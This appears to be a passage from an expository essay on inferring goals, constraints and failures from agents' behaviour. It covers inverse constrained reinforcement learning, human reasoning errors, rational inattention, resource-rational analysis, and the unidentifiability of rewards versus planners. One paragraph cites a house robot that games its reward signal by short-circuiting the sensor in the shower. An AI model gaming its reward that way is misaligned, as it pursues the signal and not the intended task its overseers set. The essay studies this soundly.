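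Fleig-Goldstein also proposes assuming as few constraints as possible until the data require another, because hypotheses with fewer constraints are easier to refute. One forgotten list refutes the claim that a person has no memory limit, but no number of perfectly recalled lists refutes the claim that the person has some limit, because the limit might appear at a longer list. He argues that a researcher who follows this rule will eventually reach the true set of constraints and never abandon it, provided that the candidate sets can be put in a suitable order. The rule helps more with deciding when to add a constraint than with deciding which one to add. When the corridor agent first walks away from the coin, poor eyesight and a habit of turning right are both candidates, and he sees no general way to rank constraints of different kinds.

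### An algorithm that explains behaviour by constraints

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer a reward from an agent's behaviour. Scobee and Sastry reverse part of the problem by treating the reward as known and inferring constraints. Their method starts from a model of the environment, a reward and recordings of a demonstrator. It assumes that the demonstrator is *noisily optimal*, meaning that it usually takes paths with a high reward and sometimes takes worse ones. In an environment without chance events, the probability of a path ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

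P(ξ) = e^(β × R(ξ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^(β × R) over all permitted paths. The number β describes how closely the demonstrator follows the reward. At β = 0 it chooses paths at random, and as β grows it becomes a perfect optimiser.

A constraint forbids a place or an action, which removes all the paths that involve it. This makes Z smaller, so each remaining path becomes more probable. But if a constraint removes a path the demonstrator took, the probability of the recordings falls to zero. The constraint that best explains the recordings is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any demonstrated path.

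Their algorithm builds up a set of constraints as follows:

1. Start with no constraints.
2. For each candidate constraint, calculate the probability that the modelled demonstrator would take a path that violates it.
3. Among the candidates that no recording violates, pick the one with the highest probability.
4. Measure how much closer this constraint brings the model's predictions to the recorded paths.
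5. If the improvement is above a chosen threshold, add the constraint and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Suppose the corridor agent walks right in all ten recorded runs, with the coin at the left each time. It has only three possible paths: walking left, which earns 1, and walking right or staying put, which each earn 0. With β = 3, the weight e^(β × R) is about 20.1 for walking left and 1 for each of the other two paths.

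| Constraints | Z | Probability of walking right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 | 0.045 |
| No staying put | 21.1 | 0.047 |
| No entry to the left end | 2 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Forbidding the left end makes the ten recordings about 27 billion times as probable, so the algorithm adds that constraint first. The measure of fit in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here equals the natural logarithm of Z. This constraint lowers it from 3.1 to 0.7, and forbidding the agent to stay put then lowers it to 0. Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1 in their experiments, at which the algorithm adds both constraints. The only path left is the one the agent took, so the set of remaining paths is {π}, as in the first proof.

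Scobee and Sastry point out that if the algorithm may forbid any combination of situations and actions, the best solution is always to forbid everything the demonstrator did not do. One remedy is to consider only constraints from a library of plausible ones. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another, which is to penalise large sets of constraints, with a weight the researcher chooses. Scobee and Sastry themselves add simple constraints one at a time and rely on the threshold to stop the process early enough.

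The researchers tested the algorithm on a simulated 9-by-9 grid in which they had planted constraints. From 100 demonstrations, it recovered several kinds of constraint but missed a ban on one diagonal move that the agent would hardly ever have made anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred constraints could match the recorded behaviour very closely even though a high proportion of them were false. A close match to behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an agent has the constraints attributed to it.

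In another test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry had first estimated the reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the room, but it also inferred three constraints that did not exist.

Assuming near-optimality was reasonable in both tests, because the simulated agents followed the model by design and people crossing a room generally take short routes. But the assumption also prevents the algorithm from ever reporting that a demonstrator failed. Its model allows for occasional mistakes, but a worse path is never more probable than a better one. Even at β = 0, the corridor agent would walk right only a third of the time, so if it walks right ten times out of ten, a constraint will always explain the recordings better than noise does. If a large mismatch remained after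 the algorithm stopped, it would show that the model is missing something, but the algorithm cannot label what is missing as a failure.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which builds on Scobee and Sastry's method, keeps the assumption by describing the demonstrator as an expert. Scobee and Sastry summarise the reasoning behind an earlier method, by Chou and colleagues, in similar terms: if the demonstrator could have earned more reward by passing through some region and did not, a constraint must have prevented it. This inference is sensible for an expert, but applying it to an agent that may have failed assumes that the agent did not fail.

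### Blaming human errors on performance

A similar argument appears in a dispute about whether people reason badly. In the selection task, studied by the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird, people see four cards, each with one half covered. They are asked which covered halves they need to see to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also has one on the right. They need to see the covered halves of two cards, the one showing a circle on the left and the one showing no circle on the right. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) reports that only 5 out of 128 university students in one group got it right.

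The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen denied that results like this could show people to be irrational. His paper *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981) borrows the distinction between competence and performance from linguistics. Fluent speakers know the grammar of their language but still garble sentences when they are tired or distracted. Cohen argues that people likewise have a sound competence for reasoning, and that their errors come from the conditions in which they use it. He thinks the competence must be sound because the standards of good reasoning rest on ordinary people's intuitions. On this view, experiments can reveal only limits on performance.

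In terms of feasible sets, Cohen keeps the standard for a correct answer and attributes the shortfall to obstacles between people's competence and their answers. Stich reports a result that supports him: when the rule was that sealed envelopes must carry a certain stamp, 22 out of 24 people chose correctly. People can evidently handle a rule of this form, so something about the abstract version interferes. Cohen's account fits less well with the people who uncovered the cards, agreed that the card with no circle on the right broke the rule, and still insisted that they had needed to see only the other one. Inattention would not explain why they kept insisting after seeing the cards. A defender of Cohen could propose a further limit that would explain it, and could do the same for the next result that didn't fit.

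Stich rejects the claim that no experiment could demonstrate irrationality. He also answers a related argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that describing someone as having beliefs presupposes that they are rational, given their perceptual capacities, needs and history. On that view, a person who reasons badly enough has no beliefs that could be wrong. Stich replies that the people in the card experiments plainly understood the problem and believed their wrong answers. Describing them that way involves no contradiction, so their wrong answers can count as errors.

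### What the proofs require

In all three proofs, the choice of feasible set or costs depends on π. The proofs show that every policy has zero regret under some feasible set, but not that a single set gives every policy zero regret. If a set contains two policies with different scores, the lower-scoring one has positive regret.

Someone who commits to a set before the test therefore takes a risk. Suppose they say in advance that the corridor agent's only limit is that it cannot see the coin, and that the coin will be on the left 70% of the time. An agent that always goes left would have zero regret against that set, while the corridor agent, which goes right, has a regret of 0.4 that they cannot remove without changing what they said.

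Committing to one type of penalty has the same effect. Take the corridor with nine cells, where either end is four steps from the start. Suppose the coin is at each end half the time, and each step subtracts c from the reward. "Go to the coin" is worth 1 − 4c and "always right" is worth 0.5 − 4c, so going to the coin is better for every value of c. "Stay" is worth 0, which makes it the best of the four policies once c is above 0.25. A penalty per step can therefore make it optimal never to move, but it can't make it optimal always to go right.

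Icard therefore asks for objectives, programs and costs that are plausible on independent grounds. The proofs don't count against a limit that meets this condition. For example, if an engineer checks the corridor agent's camera and finds that it returns the same image wherever the coin is, the agent cannot see the coin, even though someone could have invented the same limit to excuse the agent's behaviour.

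## When does an added constraint explain a failure?

Some set of constraints fits any behaviour, so the fact that a constraint fits a failure is no evidence that the agent has it. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, and there are three things to ask for:

- *Independent grounds*: there is evidence for the constraint apart from the failure.
- *Consistency across tasks*: the same constraint holds the agent back in other tasks that need the same resource.
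- *Improvement when relaxed*: the agent does better once someone removes the constraint, by roughly the amount that the constraint supposedly cost it.

### Can the corridor agent see the coin?

Suppose someone says the corridor agent walks to the right because it cannot see the coin. Suppose also that the agent can jump over the next cell. In a new test, an experimenter puts coins in its path. The agent walks along empty floor but jumps whenever the next cell has a coin.

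A blind agent could not do this, because the coins would have no influence on its movements. The jumps are therefore evidence against the constraint, and they are independent of the behaviour in dispute. The inference needs no assumption about the agent's aims, because the agent has to detect the coins before it can jump, whether it avoids coins or treats them as obstacles.

The agent may be unable to tell coins from boxes, or it may see coins only when they are in the next cell. The experimenter can test the first possibility by adding boxes and checking whether the agent jumps over them too, and the second by seeing how the agent responds to coins further away. Short sight would explain the failure only if the agent also lacked the time or memory to search the corridor.

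Blindness would show up in other tasks too. Suppose the agent plays levels in which the coin lies on one of two ledges, and it climbs to the correct ledge 95% of the time. General blindness then cannot explain the failure in the corridor, but a narrower constraint might. The agent may see coins on ledges but not at the ends of corridors, perhaps because the end walls are the same colour as the coin. But proposing a constraint that applies only in the corridor only restates that the agent fails there.

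Relaxing a constraint gives the most direct evidence, though it can mislead when several constraints act together. In the test where the coin was at the left end 70% of the time, blindness and one-sided training together accounted for the agent's score of 0.3. If that explanation is correct, training a blind agent on levels with the new proportions should raise its score to 0.7, and also giving it sight should raise the score to 1.0. Adding sight but repeating the old training need not help, since "always right" would still earn every reward in training. An experimenter who tried only that change might wrongly conclude that the agent could already see. Fleig-Goldstein describes a similar case in astronomy, where an interaction between Jupiter and Saturn masked an anomaly in the orbit of Uranus until astronomers accounted for the interaction.

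An improvement with the new camera can also be misleading, because changing the camera usually means retraining the agent, and retraining might have produced a coin-seeker even with the old camera. The developer should therefore retrain several agents with the old camera for comparison.

In a study that Icard describes, Richard Lewis and colleagues tested whether processing delays help explain how people read. Participants saw rows of six four-letter strings and had to say whether every string was a word. The researchers set the delays in their model from existing evidence about how long signals take to travel from the brain to the eye and how long the brain needs to prepare a movement. This left only two open settings, which determined when a reader moves on to the next string and when the reader answers. The researchers calculated the best settings for three payoff schemes that weighted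 speed and accuracy differently, instead of fitting the settings to the participants. People's behaviour was close to the calculated optimum in all three, and models without the delays matched it less well. The researchers could remove the delays only from the model, not from a person, so the result shows that the delays help to predict how people read, but it doesn't show how people would read without them.

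### Can choices refute a cost that nobody has measured?

The effort of attention is harder to measure than a delay, and someone who can assign any penalty to it can make any single choice look optimal. They have less freedom if the same penalties must explain several choices.

In 2015, the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean gave necessary and sufficient conditions for an agent's choices to be consistent with optimal learning under some cost of information, as *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) summarises the result. In their setting, an agent faces several decision problems. The researcher knows how likely each situation is and the reward for each action in it, and records how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The researcher does not know what the agent looked at or how costly looking was. Caplin, Martin and colleagues explain the two conditions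 in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025).

*No improving action switches* requires, for each problem separately, that on the occasions when the agent took a given action, no other action would have scored higher on average. Suppose the coin is equally likely to be at either end of the corridor and an agent walks to the empty end 90% of the time. Reversing every choice would raise its score from 0.1 to 0.9. Poor eyesight cannot explain this, because the agent could not miss the coin so reliably without information about where it is.

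Whether an added constraint explains a failure depends on what the agent expects. When the coin is at the left end 70% of the time, an agent that always goes right would raise its score from 0.3 to 0.7 by always going left. If it knew the proportions, no cost of looking could make going right optimal. If it still expected the coin to be at the right, as it had been throughout training, going right would be optimal given that expectation.

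*No improving attention cycles* requires that an agent can't raise its total payoff across all the problems by swapping its ways of paying attention among them. Suppose an agent guesses which end the coin is at and receives a stake if it is correct. The agent is right 90% of the time when the stake is 1 and 60% of the time when the stake is 10.

As observed: 0.9 × 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.9

With the two swapped: 0.6 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6

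The swap does not change the total cost of attention, because the agent still looks carefully once and carelessly once. The agent gains 2.7 from the swap whatever the two costs are, so no fixed cost function makes the observed choices optimal.

The contradiction also appears in the costs. Let k be the extra cost of looking carefully. Looking carefully is the better choice at a stake of 1 only if k is at most 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Looking carelessly is the better choice at a stake of 10 only if k is at least 0.3 × 10 = 3, so no value of k satisfies both conditions.

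This argument assumes that looking carefully is equally hard at both stakes. Someone could reply that a large prize makes the agent nervous, so looking carefully becomes harder, but they would need separate evidence that the agent is nervous. Without it, the difficulty could vary freely with the stake, and the explanation could again fit any behavior.

When only the stake changes, as in this example, the condition is that accuracy must not fall as the stake rises. Caplin and colleagues apply the conditions to an experiment by Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh, in which people looked at 100 red and blue balls and judged whether 49 or 51 of them were red. A correct answer earned a chance at a cash prize. The figures are averages over the participants.

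| Chance of the prize for a correct answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 5% | 67% |
| 40% | 71% |
| 70% | 72% |
| 95% | 75% |

Accuracy rises with the stake, so these choices pass. Going from 67% to 71% accuracy is worth 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 percentage points of the prize at the lowest stake, where people did not make the effort, and 0.04 × 40 = 1.6 points at the next stake, where they did. If people chose optimally, the hidden cost of the extra attention was between 0.2 and 1.6 points.

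The same figures are evidence against a fixed limit on perception. People who got 71% right at the higher stake could have done so at the lower one, and would have gained about 0.2 points. Caplin and colleagues prove that a fixed set of ways to learn, with no penalty for using any of them, can explain choices only if no such gain is available. They found such gains in tasks that involved counting balls or recognising shapes, but no strong evidence of them when people judged the size of an angle. So in most of these tasks people could have done better, though doing better may not have been worth the effort. An image classifier trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays also violated the condition for a fixed limit, but it met Caplin and Dean's two conditions.

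Passing those two conditions is weak evidence that the supposed cost exists. Someone who is 67% accurate at every stake passes, and a researcher who tests only one stake can't compare accuracy across stakes. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) relates the conditions to an older test in economics, which checks whether a shopper's purchases at different prices could all maximise one utility function. That test has the same weakness, since a single purchase always passes.

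### Two human errors explained by limited resources

Some psychologists explain errors of judgement by this kind of trade-off between accuracy and effort. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) describe the method in *Resource-rational analysis*. It extends John Anderson's rational analysis in that the researcher also proposes a class of mental procedures and the effort each one takes, then works out which procedure best balances accuracy and effort. If people behave differently, the researcher may revise these assumptions too.

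One of the errors is *anchoring*. People's estimates of the percentage of African countries in the United Nations move towards a number they have just seen on a roulette wheel. Falk Lieder and colleagues model this as a search that stops early. In their model, a person starts from the anchor, considers a random change, keeps it if the new number seems more plausible, and repeats this for some number of steps. More steps bring the estimate closer to what the person believes but take more time.

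In a simplified example, the anchor is 32 points from the person's best estimate, and each adjustment halves the remaining distance. The total loss is the distance left plus a penalty for the time spent.

| Adjustments | Distance left | Total loss at a cost of 3 per adjustment | Total loss at a cost of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 1 | 16 | 19 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 8.5 |
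| 4 | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 8.5 |

With a penalty of 3 per adjustment, it is best to stop after three adjustments, when the estimate is still 4 points off. Halving the penalty makes it best to stop after four, which reduces the error to 2 points. The model therefore predicts that relaxing the constraint will improve the estimate. Icard reports that money, time pressure, mental load and alcohol all influence anchoring, which is consistent with a limit on resources.

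According to Fleig-Goldstein, the model also reproduces the less obvious finding that paying people for accuracy reduces the bias when they come up with the anchor themselves, but not when the experimenter supplies it. If payment only made people willing to spend more time, we would expect less bias in both cases, so this result tests more of the model than its penalty for time. The model's close numerical match to other experiments is weaker evidence, because the researchers fitted several of its settings, including the trade-off between time and accuracy, to the data.

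The other case is categorisation, such as learning which insects sting. In Anderson's analysis, the ideal method considers every way of grouping the insects seen so far. There are 52 ways to group five insects and 115,975 ways to group ten, so Anderson could not compute the ideal answer for realistic cases. He assumed instead that people commit to the most probable grouping after each new insect.

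Adam Sanborn and colleagues thought this assumption arbitrary and compared it with other approximations. In one, the mind keeps a small number of groupings, drawn at random according to their probability. Keeping 100 came close to the ideal, but keeping only one matched people's behavior best. It reproduced two human errors: people's categories depend on the order in which they see the objects, and if a grouping has a 10% chance of being correct, about 10% of people choose it, even when another is far more likely.

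Keeping more than one grouping would give better predictions, so the model has to account for why people keep only one. Fleig-Goldstein quotes a 2014 thesis in which Icard estimated, by simulation, that the benefit of a second sample is only 1–2% of the difference in payoff between a correct and an incorrect prediction. Icard suggests that the time, space and energy needed for a second sample outweigh this benefit.

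The estimate comes from assuming that people make the best use of their resources, not from measuring what a sample costs. Suppose a correct prediction pays $1 more than an incorrect one. If people take only one sample, the assumption implies that a second would cost them at least 1–2 cents. With $100 at stake, a second sample would be worth $1–2, so if people still take only one, a theorist can raise the estimate to at least $1–2, and can keep raising it as the prize grows. Only a fall in accuracy at higher stakes would rule out every fixed cost. Fleig-Goldstein says the next step is to build the estimated costs into the model and check whether it predicts behaviour better in other areas, which would guard against inventing costs to fit the behaviour already observed.

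Icard had better support for a related estimate. Always keeping the most probable grouping would do slightly better than drawing one at random, but he argues that removing the randomness would take energy, and he cites separate evidence that the brain's computations are noisy. This gives some independent reason to think that removing the randomness takes energy, but it doesn't establish how much.

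### Does a good fit show that people are rational?

Critics of resource-rational analysis argue that, for most experimental tasks, a researcher can find assumptions that make behaviour look close to rational. For example, people tend to give too little weight to probabilities that an experimenter states explicitly. They may be making the best decisions they can with a distorted sense of the probabilities, or they may have a more accurate sense of them and use it badly. In the title of a 2012 paper, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called Bayesian explanations in psychology "just-so stories". They objected that modellers can adjust too many assumptions after seeing the data. Critics want any claim that people are rational to rest on models with every setting fixed in advance, including how far each person misjudges probabilities. They also want researchers to test any limit they add on fresh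 data, preferably under new conditions.

Lieder and Griffiths describe their approach as a methodological device, not a claim that people are perfectly resource-rational, and say that it is too early to know how well people use their limited resources. Their procedure allows a researcher to stop while a substantial gap remains between people and the model, provided the researcher has made reasonable attempts to represent the constraints accurately. The approach can therefore find shortfalls, and sometimes does. In some quick perceptual tasks, for example, people collect more evidence before answering than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy requires.

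Defenders of the approach also accept that constraints need empirical support. They acknowledge that a poor strategy and a limited resource can produce the same error, and say that assuming optimality helps to distinguish the two. Assuming optimality is a sensible way to generate hypotheses about how the mind works, but it doesn't help to decide whether an agent could have done better, because it already rules out a poor strategy.

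There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that a limited mind makes the best use of its resources. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution, learning and development have already found good mental shortcuts for most decisions. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, prove that finding the optimal design is itself computationally intractable, meaning that it takes astronomical resources in all but trivially small cases. Evolution may still have found good designs, since an intractable problem can have easy special cases or useful approximations, but we can't assume that it found the best design possible within the constraints. Lieder and Griffiths themselves expect people's shortcuts to be less than optimal, because the processes that produce them are also limited.

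Biologists have had a similar dispute. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained in 1979 that when one adaptive explanation of a trait failed, biologists usually replaced it with another, and attributed any remaining imperfection to a trade-off between competing needs. Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith argued in 1990 that biologists use optimality models to test their understanding of an organism's constraints, not to show that natural selection produces optimal organisms. This is a good defence of optimality as a research tool, but a model's good fit does not show that the animal could not have done better.

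### Using failures to find constraints

Fleig-Goldstein treats a mismatch with the optimum as the start of an investigation. His method has four steps:

1. Describe the task and the environment, assume as few constraints as possible, and work out the best behaviour.
2. Compare it with what the agent does, and look for a systematic difference.
3. Find the conditions under which performance drops.
4. Add the constraint that those conditions point to, work out the best behaviour again, and look for what is still unexplained.

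He compares this to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Uranus was not following the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, so astronomers used the discrepancy to work out where an unseen planet might be, and then saw Neptune through a telescope. But the same reasoning can lead to a cause that does not exist. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, which would have accounted for an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers never found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the anomaly.

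The conditions in the third step, such as the list length at which recall fails, keep the method from simply renaming failures. Fleig-Goldstein calls them the constraint's external handle. Its internal handle is whatever in the brain produces the limit, which behaviour alone may not reveal. In the corridor, an experimenter could place coins at different distances on each side of the agent. If the agent collects coins within three cells on either side and misses those further away, the relevant condition is distance, which suggests short sight. If it collects coins on the right at any distance but misses those on the left even in the next cell, the relevant condition is the side.

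His argument that the method converges on the truth depends on the same asymmetry as the argument about memory. A failure can reveal a limit, but no run of successes can rule one out. Suppose an agent has found every coin up to 20 cells away. A researcher who insists that it has a sight limit will be wrong forever if it has none. A researcher who proposes a limit and then drops it after many successes may abandon a correct answer, because the agent might still miss a coin 21 cells away. Waiting for a miss before proposing a limit avoids both mistakes.

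This argument requires a suitable order among the candidate sets of constraints. Every constraint also has to affect behaviour in some task that the researcher eventually tries, and the researcher has to distinguish a real limit from a chance mistake, which may take more than one missed coin.

Evidence must also accumulate, so running one test must never prevent an experimenter from running another. This can fail with people, because someone who has learned a list cannot unlearn it. Fleig-Goldstein proposes testing different people, which assumes that their minds share a common structure. This is less of a problem with a trained program, because an experimenter can start each test from the same saved copy.

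Even if all these assumptions hold, the guarantee sets no deadline for finding every constraint, and the researcher never learns that the last one has been found. The guarantee also applies only to questions about which constraints an agent has. Fleig-Goldstein argues that no method is sure to converge on how well someone's confidence generally matches their accuracy, because future results can always change the measured match again.

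The method converges on a list of constraints in Fleig-Goldstein's broad sense. If an agent ignores coins on its left, that tendency would be on the list, because it lowers the score under conditions that an experimenter can specify. Its inclusion would not show whether the agent is unable to collect those coins or is heading for the right-hand end. In *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, Fleig-Goldstein lists a wrong assumption of optimality as one possible reason for a discrepancy. His later definition removes that possibility by making every agent optimal relative to its constraints.

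Further tests can narrow down what the entry means. An agent can walk left if it steps left to avoid a falling rock, can tell coins from boxes if it jumps over coins but not boxes, and can see objects on its left if it goes left to pick up a key. It might still be unable to combine these abilities, but that claim adds a new constraint and needs evidence.

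## Can behaviour alone separate wrong goals from poor planning?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone does not determine an agent's goal, even if we know what the agent would do in every situation. The corridor agent may be planning badly to reach the coin or planning well to reach the right-hand end, and both accounts predict every movement it makes.

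The paper is about whether a machine could work out what a person wants by watching what the person does, but its proofs apply to anything that has a policy.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into two parts. The reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, and represents the agent's goal. The *planner* p maps reward functions to policies, so p(R) is the policy the agent would follow if R were its reward. The planner accounts for all of the agent's skill and error. A perfect planner returns the best policy for any reward, while a short-sighted one returns policies that neglect distant rewards.

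A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer knows π and the environment, and has to find the pair that correctly describes the agent.

Theorem: for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

Proof: let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Then p(R) = π.

So observing the agent doesn't rule out any reward function, only planners that never return π, whatever the reward. The proof is as short as the one showing that any behaviour can be excused by narrowing the feasible set, and it works in a similar way, because we can attribute any mismatch between the reward and the behaviour to the planner.

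Armstrong and Mindermann also construct three "degenerate" pairs compatible with any given policy. For the corridor agent, whose policy is always to move right, the pairs are as follows.

| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for staying | Reward for right | What the planner does | How well the agent does by this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | Returns "always right" for any reward | As well as possible |
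| Greedy | 0 | 0 | 1 | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | As well as possible |
| Anti-greedy | 0 | 0 | −1 | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | As badly as possible |

The indifferent planner ignores its reward. The greedy planner receives a reward for whatever the agent already does. The last pair reverses the sign of that reward and makes the planner prefer low rewards to high ones, so the two changes cancel. The agent makes the same movements in all three cases, but its regret is zero under the first two accounts and as high as possible under the third.

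Tests can still establish how often the agent gets the coin and whether its movements depend on where the coins are, because these are facts about the policy itself. The theorem limits what tests can show about why the agent falls short. An agent that detects the coin and walks away from it may have a reward for the right-hand end, or it may have a reward for the coin and a planner that misuses what it detects.

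### How much harm can the ambiguity do?

A helper that doesn't know an agent's reward may serve it badly. Suppose the helper must walk to one end of the corridor on the agent's behalf. The agent's reward is either 1 for the right end and 0 for the left, or the reverse. If the helper goes right with probability q, its expected score is q under the first reward and 1 − q under the second. The best possible score is 1 in both cases, so its expected regrets are 1 − q and q. These add up to 1, so the larger is at least 0.5. The helper achieves this minimum by choosing each end with equal probability.

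The general result comes from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied agents that see a possibly false reward signal. Their proof pairs each reward with its reverse. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each of t steps, and a policy collects a total of G under some reward R. Under the reversed reward, 1 − R, it collects t − G. If the best and worst totals under R are M and m, the best total under the reverse is t − m. The two regrets are therefore

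M − G and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest regret any policy could have under R, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Applying this to the reward with the largest M − m shows that every policy risks at least half of the worst possible regret.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a house robot that gets its maximum reward signal by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits the sensor. If the robot knows nothing about how the signal can go wrong, either the shower reward or the reward for baking cakes may be false. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to a helper that knows nothing about the planner. The bound is a worst case over every possible reward, including those nobody would take seriously, so it doesn't predict how badly a helper with sensible assumptions would do.

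### Would a preference for simple explanations help?

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple planner–reward pairs does not rule out the degenerate ones. Such a preference often removes the problem in results of this kind, which usually depend on treating every hypothesis equally. They measure a pair's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that describes it in a given programming language.

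Take the simplest pair (p, R) that is compatible with the agent's policy. A program that describes it needs only a little more code to describe a degenerate pair:

1. Apply p to R, which gives π.
2. For the indifferent planner, add an instruction to ignore the reward and return π.
3. For the greedy planner, add a reward of 1 for any action that matches π and 0 for any other, and an instruction to pick the highest.
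4. For the anti-greedy planner, reverse the signs of both parts.

If the additions never take more than c bits, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the simplest compatible pair. If the simplest pair takes 10,000 bits and c is 200, the degenerate pairs take at most 10,200. By the same argument, any pair (p, R) has a partner with both signs reversed whose length differs by at most c. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish an agent that plans well for R from one that plans perversely for the opposite of R.

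The limit on how many bits the conversions add is an assumption about the language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if these conversions never add more than c bits, and "reasonable" if c seems intuitively small enough. They admit that the result is false in some languages. For example, someone could design a language in which the string "0" stands for one chosen pair and every other pair needs a very long program. How to define a reasonable language in general is a long-standing open problem. But the conversions use very basic operations, such as looping through a list to find its largest number, so c is plausibly small in ordinary languages.

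The proofs show that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any compatible pair. They don't show that the sensible pair is more complex. If it were just as short, simplicity would at least keep it among the leading candidates. Armstrong and Mindermann state as a conjecture that for humans it is longer, and support this with three informal arguments:

- A sensible account of a person has to include the exact size of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.
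- People disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. A sensible account therefore contains information about whoever is judging, which the policy of the person being judged does not supply.
- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences for a very long time without success.

These arguments are reasonable for humans but weaker for the corridor agent. "It wants to reach the right-hand end and plans well" may be about as short as any degenerate description. But the proof about reversed signs still applies, so an equally simple account is that the agent wants to avoid the right-hand end and plans as badly as it can.

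Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. A measure that also counts running time might penalise the greedy pair, whose planner has to evaluate π once for every available action, but the indifferent pair evaluates π only once. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone still allows the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone still allows the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward to be similarly complex would exclude all three pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that other degenerate pairs could divide the complexity in any proportion.

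### Why more tests do not settle it

Researchers knew earlier of another ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward from behaviour, that arises even if the agent plans perfectly. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides this ambiguity into two kinds.

*Representational* ambiguity comes from the way we write rewards down, and most of it is harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four places lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, just as prices in cents lead to the same choices as prices in dollars. A reward of zero everywhere also fits any behaviour.

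*Experimental* ambiguity arises when the tests so far don't distinguish two rewards that would lead to different choices elsewhere. The corridor agent's training left this ambiguity, because the coin never moved. If a perfect planner still goes right after the experimenter moves the coin to the left, its reward was not for the coin. Amin and Singh prove that a small number of well-chosen environments can remove this ambiguity completely if the experimenter can choose where every action leads. They also show that when the experimenter must choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related proof that observing behaviour in sufficiently different environments can guarantee that an inferred reward carries over to new ones, even if the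 observer hasn't fully identified the agent's reward.

In the corridor, moving the coin rules it out as the agent's goal only because we assumed that the agent plans perfectly. Without that assumption, the agent's goal may be the coin even though its planner returns "always right". Testing more levels doesn't help, because we can treat all the levels as one large environment, and the theorem applies to the agent's policy there too.

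### Assuming that the agent is roughly rational

The usual solution is to assume a planner. The most common choice after perfect optimality is noisy rationality, which Scobee and Sastry also assume when they infer constraints. Assuming noisy rationality rules out the anti-greedy planner and usually leads to sensible inferences when people do something they are good at.

Assuming that an agent makes only random mistakes rules out systematic poor planning before any behaviour is observed. Scobee and Sastry's method fixes the reward, so it has to use a constraint to explain why the corridor agent keeps walking away from the coin. If the observer infers the reward instead, the best explanation is that the agent's goal is to be at the right-hand end.

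*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same problem with a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work, but a model of noisy rationality can't represent a systematic underestimate, so it can't distinguish her from a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

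A bias would cause much less trouble if the observer knew about it, and it can even help reveal what a person wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole, with rewards of different sizes above and below. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their movement doesn't show which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism learns more from this person than from the rational one.

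### Learning the planner from known rewards

An observer who knows what an agent wants in some tasks can learn how it plans from its behaviour in those tasks, then use that to infer its reward in other tasks. This works only if the agent plans the same way in all the tasks, which Shah and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption.

The researchers tested the idea on simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. The twelve kinds of agent included optimal, short-sighted and overconfident ones, with and without random noise. In one method, a neural network learned the planner from 7,000 examples with known rewards, and the researchers then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In another, where they knew none of the rewards, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the observed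 behaviour. They scored each method by how much true reward an optimal planner would collect if it pursued the inferred reward.

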